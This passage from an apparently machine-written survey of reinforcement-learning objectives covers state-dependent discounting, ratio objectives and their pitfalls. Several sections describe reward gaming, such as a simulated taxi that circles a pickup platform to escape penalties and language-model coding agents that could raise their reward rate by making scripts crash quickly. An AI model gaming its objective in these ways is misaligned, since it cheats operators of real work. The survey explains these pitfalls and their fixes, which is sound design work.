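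Another approach is to plan for the worst model consistent with the data. Meggendorfer and colleagues treat this as a game in which an opponent picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Their method covers SSP and gives error bounds at any time during the computation, provided the designer knows which transitions are possible. It can solve models with a million states in under a minute.

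Chen and colleagues found the number of samples that is both necessary and sufficient in the worst case, again leaving out constants and logarithms:

B⋆³SA / (c_min ε²).

With the numbers above and ε = 1, the formula gives 32 million samples. Lowering c_min to 0.001 raises this to 3.2 billion, even if the optimal policy never uses the lowest-cost action. Low-cost actions are hard to rule out because one with cost 0.1 per attempt may still be the best if it reaches the goal once in 200 attempts, and checking this takes many samples. If the designer knows that the optimal policy needs at most T̄ steps on average, T̄ can replace B⋆/c_min in the formula. With T̄ = 50, the formula gives 8 million samples instead of 32 million.

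When c_min is 0 and there is no such T̄, there may be no number of samples that is enough. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the agent can wait at no cost or enter the goal at a cost of ½. As in the earlier examples with rare transitions, the agent can't rule out a tiny chance that waiting leads somewhere else. If it leads to the goal, the agent should wait, and if it leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs 1, the agent should enter the goal directly. The wrong choice in either case adds ½ to the expected cost. A positive c_min limits the problem because a long wait then has a high cost.

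The designer can also choose the best policy among those that reach the goal in at most T steps on average. That policy may have to randomise. Suppose one action costs 1 and always reaches the goal, and another is free and reaches it with probability ⅓. With T = 2, the best policy takes the free action with probability ¾ at each step, and its expected total cost is ½.

The results so far assume a simulator that can start from any state. If the agent can only run episodes from the start state, the worst-case number of samples is at least of order A^B⋆/ε when there are more than B⋆ + 3 states. For A = 4, B⋆ = 20 and ε = 1, that is about a trillion. The hard cases have a group of states that the agent rarely enters. The agent still needs data from these states, because without it the agent could incur an enormous cost before finding its way out.

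A paid exit removes this problem as well. With an exit at cost J, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about

B⋆³SA/(c_min ε²) + B⋆J⁴S²A²/(c_min³ ε)

samples. The choice of J then involves a trade-off. A high J keeps the agent away from traps, as in the example where it had to exceed 200, but doubling J multiplies the second term of this bound by 16. The lower bound that they prove grows only in proportion to J, so a better algorithm may exist.

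## Discount factors that vary with the state

Reachability and stochastic shortest path (SSP) problems are special cases of variable discounting in which every discount factor is either 0 or 1. Other tasks can use factors between 0 and 1, and sometimes above 1. But when the factor depends on the state, the agent's actions affect how heavily it discounts the future, which can change its behaviour in ways the designer didn't intend.

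### The sum and its Bellman equation

Let γ(s, a, s′) be the factor on the transition from s to s′ under action a, and let γₜ be the factor on the transition into step t. The score of a run is

G₀ = r₀ + γ₁r₁ + γ₁γ₂r₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃r₃ + …

Each reward is multiplied by the factors of all the transitions before it. Every term after the first contains γ₁, so G₀ = r₀ + γ₁G₁, where G₁ is the same kind of sum starting one step later. Taking expectations for a stationary, deterministic policy π gives

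V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) γ(s, π(s), s′) V(s′).

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that the discount factor is inside the sum, because it may depend on s′. We again take the maximum over actions to get the optimal value.

The discount factor may be random, but White shows that only its mean for each transition matters. For example, if a machine survives a transition with probability 0.9, we can use a factor of 1 when it survives and 0 when it breaks, or 0.9 every time.

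### Ending an episode with a factor of 0

White's example is a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, in which the agent can move left or right. Each step has a reward of −1. Moving right from s₃ ends the episode and takes the agent back to s₁ to start another. The discount factor γ(s₃, right, s₁) is 0 to mark the end of the episode, and every other factor is 1. An agent that always moves right then has values of −3, −2 and −1 in the three states, although the run never stops. The learning algorithm needs no special code for the end of an episode, because the factor of 0 removes the next episode from the update.

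A discount factor that depends only on the state the agent enters can't do this. If entering s₁ has a factor of 0, moving left from s₂ also counts as ending the episode. Moving left then scores −1 and moving right scores −2, so the agent turns back and never reaches the end of the chain. If entering s₃ has a factor of 0 instead, moving right from s₂ scores −1 when it should score −2, and moving right from s₃ no longer ends the episode.

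We can make a state-based discount factor depend on the transition by inserting an extra state into each transition and attaching the factor to that state. If the original environment has n states and k actions, White's construction has up to kn² + n states, or 40,100 for 100 states and 4 actions. Two tasks in the same environment may also need different extra states, whereas transition-based factors leave the environment unchanged.

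### When the sum is finite

Define a matrix A whose entry for s and s′ is the transition probability under the policy times the factor. The Bellman equation becomes V = r + AV, and substituting it into itself n times gives

V = r + Ar + A²r + … + Aⁿ⁻¹r + AⁿV.

If Aⁿ shrinks to 0 as n grows, the last term vanishes and V is the sum of the series, so the equation has exactly one solution. The powers Aⁿ shrink to 0 exactly when the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. With a constant discount factor γ, the spectral radius is γ.

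Single factors may therefore exceed 1. Suppose the agent alternates between two states with a reward of 1 in each, and the factor is 1.2 on leaving the first and 0.7 on leaving the second. Then

- V₁ = 1 + 1.2V₂
- V₂ = 1 + 0.7V₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V₁ = 2.2 + 0.84V₁, so V₁ = 13.75 and V₂ = 10.625. A full cycle multiplies later rewards by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the spectral radius is √0.84, about 0.92. In value iteration, an error of 1 in the estimate of V₂ becomes an error of 1.2 in V₁ after one round, but every two rounds reduce each error by 16 per cent.

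If the second factor is raised to 0.85, the product is 1.02 and the rewards add up to infinity. The two equations still have a solution, V₁ = −110 and V₂ = −92.5, and a program that solves linear equations will return it without reporting an error. Negative values from positive rewards are clearly wrong, but with rewards of both signs the mistake would be harder to notice.

Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, use the same condition to price an asset whose dividends depend on the state of the economy. When all factors and dividends are positive, a unique positive price exists if and only if the spectral radius is below 1.

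A depends on the agent's policy, so the designer should check the condition for every stationary policy. If all rewards are positive, a policy that fails the condition has an infinite value from some state. When all factors are between 0 and 1, White gives a simpler test for policies that keep visiting every state. Such a policy meets the condition if it sometimes takes a transition with a factor below 1. If a policy can avoid all such transitions forever, A has a spectral radius of 1, which is why the agent walking between two rooms caused a problem for the reachability equations.

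### Axioms that allow factors above 1

Bowling and colleagues limit the factor to at most 1 through one of their axioms. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a varying factor without this limit. The preferences are over prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Four of the seven axioms are a version of the expected utility axioms described earlier. The other three are:

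- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies produce the same behaviour from a state, they are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: once an action is fixed, the ranking of what to do afterwards is the same before the action as after it.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching as n grows.

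The first four axioms give a utility function U. Now fix a state s and an action a. By dynamic consistency, two quantities rank all later policies Π in the same way: the utility of taking a and then following Π, and the expected utility of following Π from the next state. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only by a constant and a positive scale. If we call these R(s, a) and Γ(s, a), then

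U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

This is the Bellman equation with a varying discount factor. Γ can be 1 or more at some steps, because horizon continuity requires only that the compounded factor shrink toward zero over many steps. With finitely many states and a varied enough set of policies, this requirement is the spectral-radius condition.

Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein derived the same equation, but with factors of at most 1, because they assumed that every sequence has a bounded utility, even one that repeats a single step forever. Pitis objects that such a sequence may be impossible. For example, no chess game consists of one opening move repeated forever. Expected utility can then be finite even with a factor above 1. Suppose an agent on a high path gets a reward of 25 per step with a factor of 1.2, and at each step has a ½ chance of slipping to a lower path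 whose utility is 80. The utility of the high path is U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5. A run in which the agent never slips has an infinite total, but its probability is 0.

Pitis also shows what a fixed factor can't express. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and it can step down one level at a time but never up. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
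|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| Middle path, stepping down now | 80 |
| Middle path, stepping down after one step | 70 |
| High path, going all the way down now | 70 |
| High path, going all the way down after one step | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |

With a fixed factor γ, the second and third rows require a reward of 70 − 80γ for a step along the middle path, and the fourth and fifth require 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path. The middle-path reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever always has a higher value than staying on the high path forever, which contradicts the last two rows. Factors that differ between the paths remove the conflict. With a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 on the high path, staying there forever has a value of 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. With a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 on the middle path, staying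 there forever has a value of 0. These rewards and factors also match the rows with a one-step delay.

A fixed discount factor can still reproduce the best policy. If U* is the utility of acting optimally, the reward U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)] gives the right optimal policy and values for any γ below 1. But the designer has to know U* already, and the ranking of other policies may be wrong, as in the cliff example.

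Choosing the factors is difficult in practice because values are very sensitive to them. Pitis points out that raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant positive reward by over 10 per cent. With a factor for every state and action, the designer has to set many such numbers accurately.

### The incentive to move between discount factors

Suppose the agent can stay forever in state X, where the discount factor is 0.5, or in state Y, where it is 0.9, and staying in either gives a reward of −1 per step. Staying in X has a value of −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2, and staying in Y has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The agent chooses X because future negative rewards count for less there. If it starts in Y and can reach X in one step, it will accept a reward as low as −8.2 for that step, because −8.2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −10. If staying instead gives a reward of +1 per step, the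 values are 2 for X and 10 for Y, so the agent chooses Y.

An agent that can expect only negative rewards should break down early if the discount factors are real survival probabilities and a breakdown does no harm. If a breakdown does do harm, the designer has to add a penalty for it to the reward, because under the discount factor alone the end of the run has a value of 0.

The example also shows that adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's choice when the discount factor varies with the state. Under a fixed factor, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking stays the same. In the example, adding 2 to every reward changes −1 to +1 and reverses the choice. A designer who shifts the rewards to average 0 could therefore change the task by accident.

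White reports a case of this incentive in a simulated taxi, which has to collect a passenger and deliver them to another platform. Most steps have a reward of −1, with small extra penalties for turning that double when the passenger is on board. White treated the pickup as a subgoal and discounted the future there in three ways:

| Discounting at the pickup | What the taxi does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
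| Factor of 0.1 on the pickup transition | Delivers the passenger by the best route | −7.7 |
| Factor of 0 on the pickup transition | Arrives facing the wrong way for the delivery, then makes extra turns | −8 |
| Factor of 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup platform with the passenger on board | Keeps leaving the platform and coming back | Never delivers |

In the last version, each return to the platform cuts off all later penalties. Going back has a value of −2.6, which is better than that of driving to the destination. Attaching the factor to the pickup itself prevents this, because the taxi can't pick up a passenger who is already on board. A factor of 0 is safest on an event that the agent can't repeat at will. The first row also shows that a small positive factor gives the taxi an incentive to prepare for what follows the subgoal.

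### Combining people with different time preferences

An agent may serve several people, called principals, who discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts with one person who has two aims. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives

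- play for ever: 1.00
- work for ever: 3.00
- play once, then work for ever: 3.20
- play twice, then work for ever: 3.18

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent recalculates each day, it always finds that it should play one more day before working, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no joint Markov reward and discount factor avoid this problem in general, even if the discount factor can depend on the state and action. The proof assumes that the principals and the agent all satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the agent is indifferent whenever all the principals are. The aggregation method must also work for any set of principals and give each of them some influence.

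By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's value must then be a weighted sum of the principals' values, plus a constant. Take two principals with weights w₁ and w₂ and factors γ₁ and γ₂. After some action, let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value that they see between two ways of continuing. We can work out the difference for the agent before the action in two ways:

1. Combine first and then discount by the joint factor γ, which gives γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).
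2. Discount each principal's value first and then combine, which gives w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

The two results must be equal. If the second principal is indifferent and the first is not, then D₂ = 0, so γ = γ₁. Swapping their roles gives γ = γ₂. The conditions are therefore compatible only when the principals have the same discount factor.

Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. At each step, the agent multiplies principal i's weight by γᵢ/γ. In the example with a joint factor of γ = 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play falls by a factor of 5/9 per step. The reward for play is 0.5 at the first step, 0.28 at the second and 0.15 at the third, while the reward for work is always 0.3. The agent therefore plays once and then works, as planned. This reward isn't Markov in the original states, but it becomes Markov when one number per principal is added to the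 state.

The theorem doesn't determine the joint factor. The 0.9 used here is the higher of the two individual factors, and Pitis leaves the right choice open as an ethical question. The updated weights also favour patient principals. After ten steps, the weight of play is below 0.3 per cent of its original value. The initial plan binds the agent no matter how much people's preferences change later.

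As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which mixes in a share 1 − η of the current generation's weights at every step. In one example, people gradually come to value playing once every ten steps. With η = 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps. This plan scores 3.105 out of a possible 3.2 when judged from the first step, whereas ignoring past weights entirely (η = 0) scores 2.635. However, the agent no longer follows its original plan exactly.

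### Learning the factor from data

The discount factors described so far were part of the task. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the factor to improve training when the designer cares about the undiscounted or long-run total. A lower factor makes the agent rely less on its estimates of later value, which reduces noise but introduces bias. The best compromise may differ between states, so AdaGamma trains a small neural network to choose γ(s), usually between 0.9 and 0.999.

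A learned discount factor γ(s) can be used with existing algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which train a policy alongside an estimate V of its value. They fit the estimate for a state to a target, r + γ(s)V(s′). If the network that outputs γ(s) is trained to minimise the squared gap between the estimate and the target, it can reduce the gap by giving V(s′) less weight, without learning anything about the state. In a robot navigation task, this training produced nearly the same discount factor in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014.

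AdaGamma compares the one-step target with a separate estimate, built from the next five rewards and the value of the state after them. This estimate uses a single reference factor, and the network can't change it directly during an update. For example, if r = 1, V(s′) = 50 and the five-step estimate is 48, the best fit is γ(s) = 47/50 = 0.94. The standard deviation in the navigation task rose to 0.022. Wang and colleagues also add penalties that keep the factors smooth and away from their limits, but removing them all didn't cause a collapse, so the five-step comparison prevents the collapse. In this task, the collapse lowered the score only slightly, from 27.2 to 26.4.

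If V were exact for the reference factor, the best fit would be the reference factor in every state. The differences that AdaGamma learns must therefore come at least partly from errors in V, which is consistent with its purpose of controlling them. The designer can't use these differences to determine how much the future should matter in each state.

The table gives mean scores over five training runs, with standard deviations. The middle column shows the best constant factor that Wang and colleagues tried. Humanoid and Ant are simulated walking robots.

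| Algorithm and task | Constant 0.99 | Best constant | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, navigation | 27.8 ± 0.9 | 28.0 ± 1.1 (0.98) | 28.3 ± 1.1 |
| SAC, Humanoid | 5,371 ± 11 | 6,346 ± 15 (0.98) | 6,908 ± 22 |
| SAC, Ant | 3,101 ± 748 | 3,779 ± 645 (0.975) | 4,130 ± 1,155 |
| PPO, navigation | 22.6 ± 1.3 | 25.7 ± 1.3 (0.999) | 26.3 ± 0.9 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 412 ± 40 | 456 ± 28 (0.995) | 477 ± 51 |
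| PPO, Ant | 990 ± 114 | 1,065 ± 194 (0.998) | 1,172 ± 190 |

AdaGamma has the highest mean in every row, but much of its lead over 0.99 arises because 0.99 is a poor choice of constant. For SAC on Humanoid, the gain is 29 per cent over 0.99 and 9 per cent over the best constant. That 9 per cent is the clearest evidence for a varying factor. In the other rows, the lead over the best constant is smaller than AdaGamma's standard deviation. On Acrobot, a simpler control task, PPO did worse with AdaGamma than without it (−115 against −95).

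In the navigation task, AdaGamma also reduced SAC's average safety cost from 52.5 to 29.4, though the costs varied widely between runs. The reduction is hard to attribute to differences in the discount factor between states, because the learned factor averaged 0.9989, almost at its upper limit of 0.999. The factor started at 0.98, so its rise during training may have mattered more.

Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma for four weeks on about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, using it to choose which coupons to offer. AdaGamma increased orders per user more than standard SAC did, at almost the same overall rate of price discount.

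The convergence proof covers a factor that stays fixed during training and is below 1 in every state. It guarantees the best policy for that factor, which may not maximize the undiscounted total reward. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10 if the factor is always 0.9 and 1,000 if it is always 0.999. When rewards are positive, the agent therefore has an incentive to seek states with a high learned factor, even if they earn no more reward.

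## Maximising reward per unit of cost

A ratio objective divides the total reward by the total cost of obtaining it, regardless of when the reward arrives. Discounting instead weights each reward by its arrival time. The ratio suits an agent that is short of energy, money or time, but the agent can raise its score by spending less as well as by earning more.

### The ratio and its conditions

The score of a run is the limit of its total reward divided by its total cost. If both long-run averages exist, the score equals the average reward per step divided by the average cost per step. When every cost is 1, the score is the long-run average reward.

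A loop with some reward and no cost has an infinite ratio of reward to cost, even if the reward is only 0.001 per step. Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper on efficiency therefore requires a positive cost at every step. It is enough, however, that the agent can't keep looping without incurring a cost. For example, *Modelling, Reduction and Analysis of Markov Automata (extended version)* (Guck, Hatefi and colleagues, 2013) allows steps that take no time in its models of computer systems, and excludes only systems that can get stuck in such steps forever.

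Negative costs distort the ranking. A robot that collects rubbish worth 1 per step while its solar panel adds 0.5 units of energy to the battery has a ratio of 1/(−0.5) = −2, which is lower than the 0 of a robot that burns energy and collects nothing. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* extends the solution method described below to denominators of either sign, but it still maximises the ratio, so the robot with the solar panel again ranks lower.

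Negative rewards give the agent an incentive to incur unnecessary costs. If it can't avoid a reward of −4 per step, a cost of 1 per step gives a ratio of −4, while a cost of 4 gives the higher ratio of −1. Chen and colleagues assume non-negative rewards, which rules this out.

### When the cost is time

In a semi-Markov decision process, each transition takes a random length of time, called the holding time. If we use the holding time as the cost, the ratio of reward to cost is the reward per unit of time, or the reward rate.

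For example, a courier chooses among three kinds of delivery. After each one, the courier spends an unpaid hour driving back to the depot.

| Delivery | Pay | Hours out | Pay per hour out | Pay per hour, with the drive back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 1 | **3** | 1.5 |
| Medium | 8 | 4 | 2 | **1.6** |
| Long | **10** | 9 | 1.11 | 1 |

The medium delivery earns the most in the long run, but an objective that leaves out time favours the long delivery, and one that divides each delivery's pay by its own duration favours the short one.

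The optimality equation for this problem charges the agent for its time. Let ρ be the best achievable reward rate, r(s, a) the expected reward of an action and t(s, a) its expected holding time. Then

q(s, a) = r(s, a) − ρ t(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ q(s′, a′).

Each hour of a delivery reduces its net reward by ρ because the agent could have earned ρ by spending that hour as well as possible. With ρ = 1.6, the short delivery nets 3 − 1.6 × 2 = −0.2, the medium one 8 − 1.6 × 5 = 0, and the long one 10 − 1.6 × 10 = −6.

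Some holding times can be zero. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* assumes only that, for some fixed ε above 0, every action has a positive chance of taking longer than ε. This prevents the agent from making infinitely many transitions in a finite time.

### Two definitions of the expected ratio

When outcomes are random, "the expected ratio" can mean two things. For example, a coin flip might send the agent permanently into either a loop with reward 9 and cost 1 per step or a loop with reward 1 and cost 9 per step.

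- The expectation of the ratio is ½ × 9 + ½ × 1/9 ≈ 4.56.
- The ratio of the expectations is (½ × 9 + ½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 9) = 5/5 = 1.

If the alternative is a loop that always has reward 2 and cost 1, and therefore a ratio of 2, the gamble ranks higher under the first definition and the loop ranks higher under the second.

The right definition depends on what limits the agent. Suppose each robot in a large fleet takes the gamble with a battery of 90 units. Half of them run for 90 steps and earn 810 each, and the other half run for 10 steps and earn 10 each. The mean is 410, or 4.56 per unit of energy, whereas the certain loop would earn each robot 180, or 2 per unit. If every robot instead runs for 90 steps and the owner pays for the energy, the gamble earns 450 per robot on average and uses 450 units, which gives the owner 1 per unit. The certain loop earns 180 and uses only 90 units,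 which gives the owner 2 per unit.

Chen et al. and Guck et al. use the expectation of the ratio. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) uses the ratio of expectations. The semi-Markov paper divides the expected reward up to time t by t, so it fixes the amount of cost and lets the number of steps vary, like giving every robot the same battery. Under this measure, the gamble scores 4.56.

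The two definitions agree when every run has the same long-run averages. That happens when the policy leads to a single set of states that the agent keeps visiting, as Tian and Yang assume. For example, if the agent flips the coin again before every step, the average reward and average cost of each run are both 5, so both definitions give 1.

Both definitions differ from the average of the per-step ratios, which is still 4.56 under repeated flips. An agent that maximises this average makes the same mistake as the courier who always picks the short delivery.

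### Finding the best ratio with a price

Let R be a policy's average reward and C its average cost. Since C is positive, R/C is above some number λ exactly when R − λC is above 0. We can therefore check whether any policy beats the ratio λ by solving an ordinary average-reward problem in which each step has the reward r − λc. Here λ acts as a price per unit of cost. Werner Dinkelbach published the resulting method in 1967 for ratios in general:

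1. Guess a price λ, such as 0.
2. Find the policy with the highest long-run average of r − λc.
3. If that average is 0, stop. The policy has the best ratio, which is λ.
4. Otherwise, set λ to the ratio that the policy achieves and go back to step 2.

For the streams A to E, the method takes three rounds. The table shows each stream's average of r − λc.

| Price λ | A | B | C | D | E | Ratio of the winner |
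|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **3** | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | **1** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −3 | **0** | −1.5 | −6 | −4 | 1.5 |

At a price of 0, D has the highest profit because it has the highest average reward. D's ratio of 0.5 becomes the new price, at which B has the highest profit because its cost is low. At a price of 1.5, B breaks even and no stream makes a profit, so B has the best ratio.

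In a finite MDP, the method always terminates. If the winning policy's average profit M is positive, its ratio is λ + M/C, so the price λ rises to that ratio. Each new price is the ratio of some stationary deterministic policy, and there are finitely many of these, so the price can rise only finitely many times. The method also works if the first guess is too high, because the next price is still the ratio of an actual policy. Tian and Yang also bound the rate of convergence for problems in which actions don't affect later states. Once the price is at or below the best ratio, the fraction of the remaining error that each round removes is at least the lowest cost divided by the highest. For the five streams, this bound is one sixth, but the first round removed a third of the error and the second removed the rest.

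When a policy can lead to several separate loops, using a single λ for all of them maximises the ratio of expected reward to expected cost. In the coin-flip example, the gamble scores 5 and the certain loop 2 at λ = 0, so the gamble is chosen and λ becomes 1. The certain loop then scores 1 and the gamble 0, so λ becomes 2 and the method stops. Maximising the expected ratio requires a separate λ for each end component. The designer first finds the best ratio within each component, then the policy that maximises the expected ratio of the component it ends up in. Guck and colleagues solve this second step as a stochastic shortest path problem.

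Linear programming can replace the repeated rounds. Guck and colleagues make the price one of the unknowns. For a maximisation problem, their program amounts to finding the smallest k for which there are numbers x(s) with

x(s) ≥ r(s, a) − k c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) for every state and action.

The ratio of reward to cost can measure the share of time a system spends in chosen states, with time in those states as the reward and total time as the cost. In a model of a small processor grid, a processor could be active up to 99.5 per cent of the time, depending on choices that the model left open. An earlier analysis had fixed those choices and reported 90.3 per cent.

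Chen and colleagues use an optimisation program from von Essen and Jobstmann, in which the unknowns are the action frequencies. Rescaling these frequencies so that the total cost is 1 makes the program linear. One unit of cost then covers one step of B, for a reward of 1.5, or a sixth of a step of D, for a reward of 0.5.

### Learning the price and the policy together

All these methods need the transition probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate the price while its policy is still changing.

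*Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Suttle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives two algorithms for maximising the ratio of average reward to average cost. One is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value q(s, a) of every action from experience. It works on two timescales, so the weight on cost changes slowly enough for the values to adjust. With a separate table entry for each state and action, it converges to the best policy with probability 1. The other is an actor-critic method, like SAC. It also converges when its value estimate is a linear function of chosen features, but only the Q-learning method is guaranteed to reach a global optimum.

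For semi-Markov problems, we can rearrange the optimality equation so that the reward rate stands alone:

ρ = [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ] / t(s, a).

Once the values are correct, every state and action gives the same ρ. The Q-learning method in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* computes the right-hand side from a single observed transition and compares the result with its current estimate of the rate. It raises q(s, a) if the result is higher and reduces it if the result is lower. Because the holding time in the denominator is an estimate, an early value near 0 could cause a very large update. The algorithm therefore keeps the denominator above a floor that shrinks to 0 as data accumulate.

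The guarantee holds for weakly communicating problems, in which the agent can get from any state to any other within one set of states and eventually leaves all other states for good. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan and Yu, 2024) had already proved convergence for ordinary MDPs of this kind and for semi-Markov problems in which each action is a multi-step routine. The later paper covers semi-Markov problems in general and allows many more ways of estimating the rate. It relies on a companion paper that closed gaps in older stability proofs, and it reports no experiments.

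In *Fractional Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing*, Jin, Tang and colleagues (2023) keep Dinkelbach's two loops separate. The inner loop runs Q-learning with a fixed cost multiplier, and the outer loop updates the multiplier afterwards. The inner loop can stop early, once its error is a small enough fraction of the improvement still available at that multiplier. Jin and colleagues prove that the multiplier still converges, with its error shrinking by a roughly constant factor each round.

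They apply the method to phones and sensors that send computing tasks to nearby servers and need fresh results. The age of information is the time since a device generated the latest task whose result it has received. The devices minimise the long-run average age, which is the ratio of accumulated age to elapsed time. A device may do better to wait after a quick result, because a task started immediately would bring little new information.

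In a simulation with 20 devices and two servers, the method reduced the average age by 57.6 per cent in one setting compared with an agent that minimised the average of the per-task ratios. Part of this improvement comes from choosing how long to wait between tasks, which the full method did and the other agent didn't. Adding that choice to the ratio method reduced the age by up to 31.3 per cent. *Asynchronous Fractional Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (2024) extends the approach to a game between the devices, in which each device has its own price.

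Tian and Yang apply reward rates to language-model agents that write machine-learning programs. Each action is a complete script, which may run for seconds or hours. Measuring the current policy's reward rate before every update would take too long, so their method, Reward-rate Policy Gradient (RPG), estimates the rate from stored past attempts. RPG subtracts the estimated rate times the script's running time from each script's reward, then trains on the result with the standard algorithm PPO.

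The experiments compared RPG with ordinary reinforcement learning by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from data-science competitions. Within the same time budget, RPG scored 19.2 per cent better on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. On one text-classification task, ordinary training produced a script with 1,200 decision trees that ran for 13 seconds and had an error (log loss) of 0.727. RPG's script used logistic regression and reached 0.469 in 5 seconds.

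The ordinary agent's reward on these tasks didn't include time. The comparison therefore shows that penalising time helps, but a fixed penalty per second might have worked as well as a learned one. A second test is more informative because both agents' objectives favoured speed. The task was to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible, and the ordinary agent's reward was based on the time taken. By the end of the budget, RPG's margin below 3.28 was 85.7 per cent larger than the ordinary agent's.

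### Efficiency with a task that must recur

To rule out efficient but useless behaviour, Chen and colleagues require the agent to keep returning to chosen target states. They call this a surveillance task, and the agent must complete it with probability 1. Surveillance is one of the basic tasks of temporal logic. They leave general temporal-logic formulas to future work.

An exactly optimal policy may need unlimited memory, as with the robot that charges less and less often. Chen and colleagues look instead for a stationary policy within a chosen ε of the best ratio:

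1. Find the end components that contain a target state.
2. Compute the best ratio in each, ignoring the task.
3. Choose where to settle by solving an average-reward problem in which the reward in each component is its best ratio.
4. If the efficient policy misses the targets there, follow a second policy that visits every state with a small probability δ at each step.

The loss in efficiency is at most ε if δ is at most ε c_min/D, where c_min is the lowest cost of any action and D measures how much a single switch to the second policy can change later rewards and costs. For example, with ε = 0.01, c_min = 0.5 and D = 5, δ can be up to 0.001.

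The agent may then visit the targets very rarely. If a target is three steps away and the efficient policy always turns back, the agent has to follow the second policy three times in a row to reach it. Even with δ = 0.01, this happens at most about once in a million steps. The agent still formally completes the task, but a designer who needs a visit every hour would have to add that requirement.

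Chen and colleagues tested the method on a robot that collects items on a 9 × 9 grid and delivers them to two corners. Items are more likely to appear far from the corners, so the robot has to weigh finding an item sooner against making a longer trip. Under the best policy, the robot earned 0.116 reward per unit of cost and eventually circulated among six cells. Because these included a delivery point, the robot never needed the second policy, and the example doesn't test the method's last step.

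### Cheap failures and small costs

An agent can increase its reward per unit of cost by avoiding work. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take 1 minute, the other half take 9 minutes, and each completed task earns a reward of 1. If the agent completes every task, it earns 2 per 10 minutes, a rate of 0.2. If it instead makes every long task fail after 0.01 minutes, it earns 1 per 1.01 minutes, a rate of 0.99, which is almost five times as high.

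Tian and Yang ran into this problem with scripts that crash. A crash earns nothing, so its reward after the time charge is minus that charge, which is close to 0 if the script crashes immediately. A genuine attempt that earns less than the current rate scores below 0, so it can score lower than a crash. They solved this by charging every failed script for the full time limit and adding a penalty of 10. In the example above, charging 10 minutes per failure would be enough without the penalty, since abandoning the long tasks would then earn only 1 per 11 minutes.

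Penalising failures doesn't help when the agent succeeds at something trivial, like the earlier option that earned 0.01 at a cost of 0.005. If the resource has a real price, the designer can subtract the actual cost from the reward and maximise the average profit. At a price of 0.5 per unit, the trivial option makes 0.0075 per step and B makes 1. If the resource has no real price, the designer can require a minimum average reward instead.

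Errors in measuring cost also distort the ratio more when the cost is small. An option with a reward of 0.005 and a true cost of 0.005 per step has a ratio of 1, so the agent should prefer B, whose ratio is 1.5. If the energy meter reads 0.004 too low, the option's ratio appears to be 5, while B's rises only to 1.506. When the errors are random and there are many low-cost options, the agent tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated.

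The same sensitivity appears in the theory. Tian and Yang describe a 2007 algorithm by György and colleagues that estimates reward rates with a margin of error. When the shortest possible duration is small, halving it makes the margin about four times as wide, so the agent needs about 16 times as many samples to compensate. The algorithm failed in Tian and Yang's experiments until they tuned its published margins.

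Their own guarantee depends on the ratio of the longest action's duration to the shortest's. Suppose every estimate of the rate is accurate to within about 10 per cent. If the longest action takes twice as long as the shortest, the price settles between 82 and 110 per cent of the best rate. If it takes 11 times as long, the lower limit is 0 and the guarantee is almost uninformative.

A floor under the measured cost limits the damage. The floor in semi-Markov Q-learning shrinks to 0, so it protects against early sampling errors but not against a meter that always reads low. A designer who knows the lowest physically possible cost can fix the floor at that value. With a floor of 0.005 in the meter example, the lower-cost option's ratio is 1 again, and B has the higher ratio.

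## Objectives that depend only on the limit of the rewards

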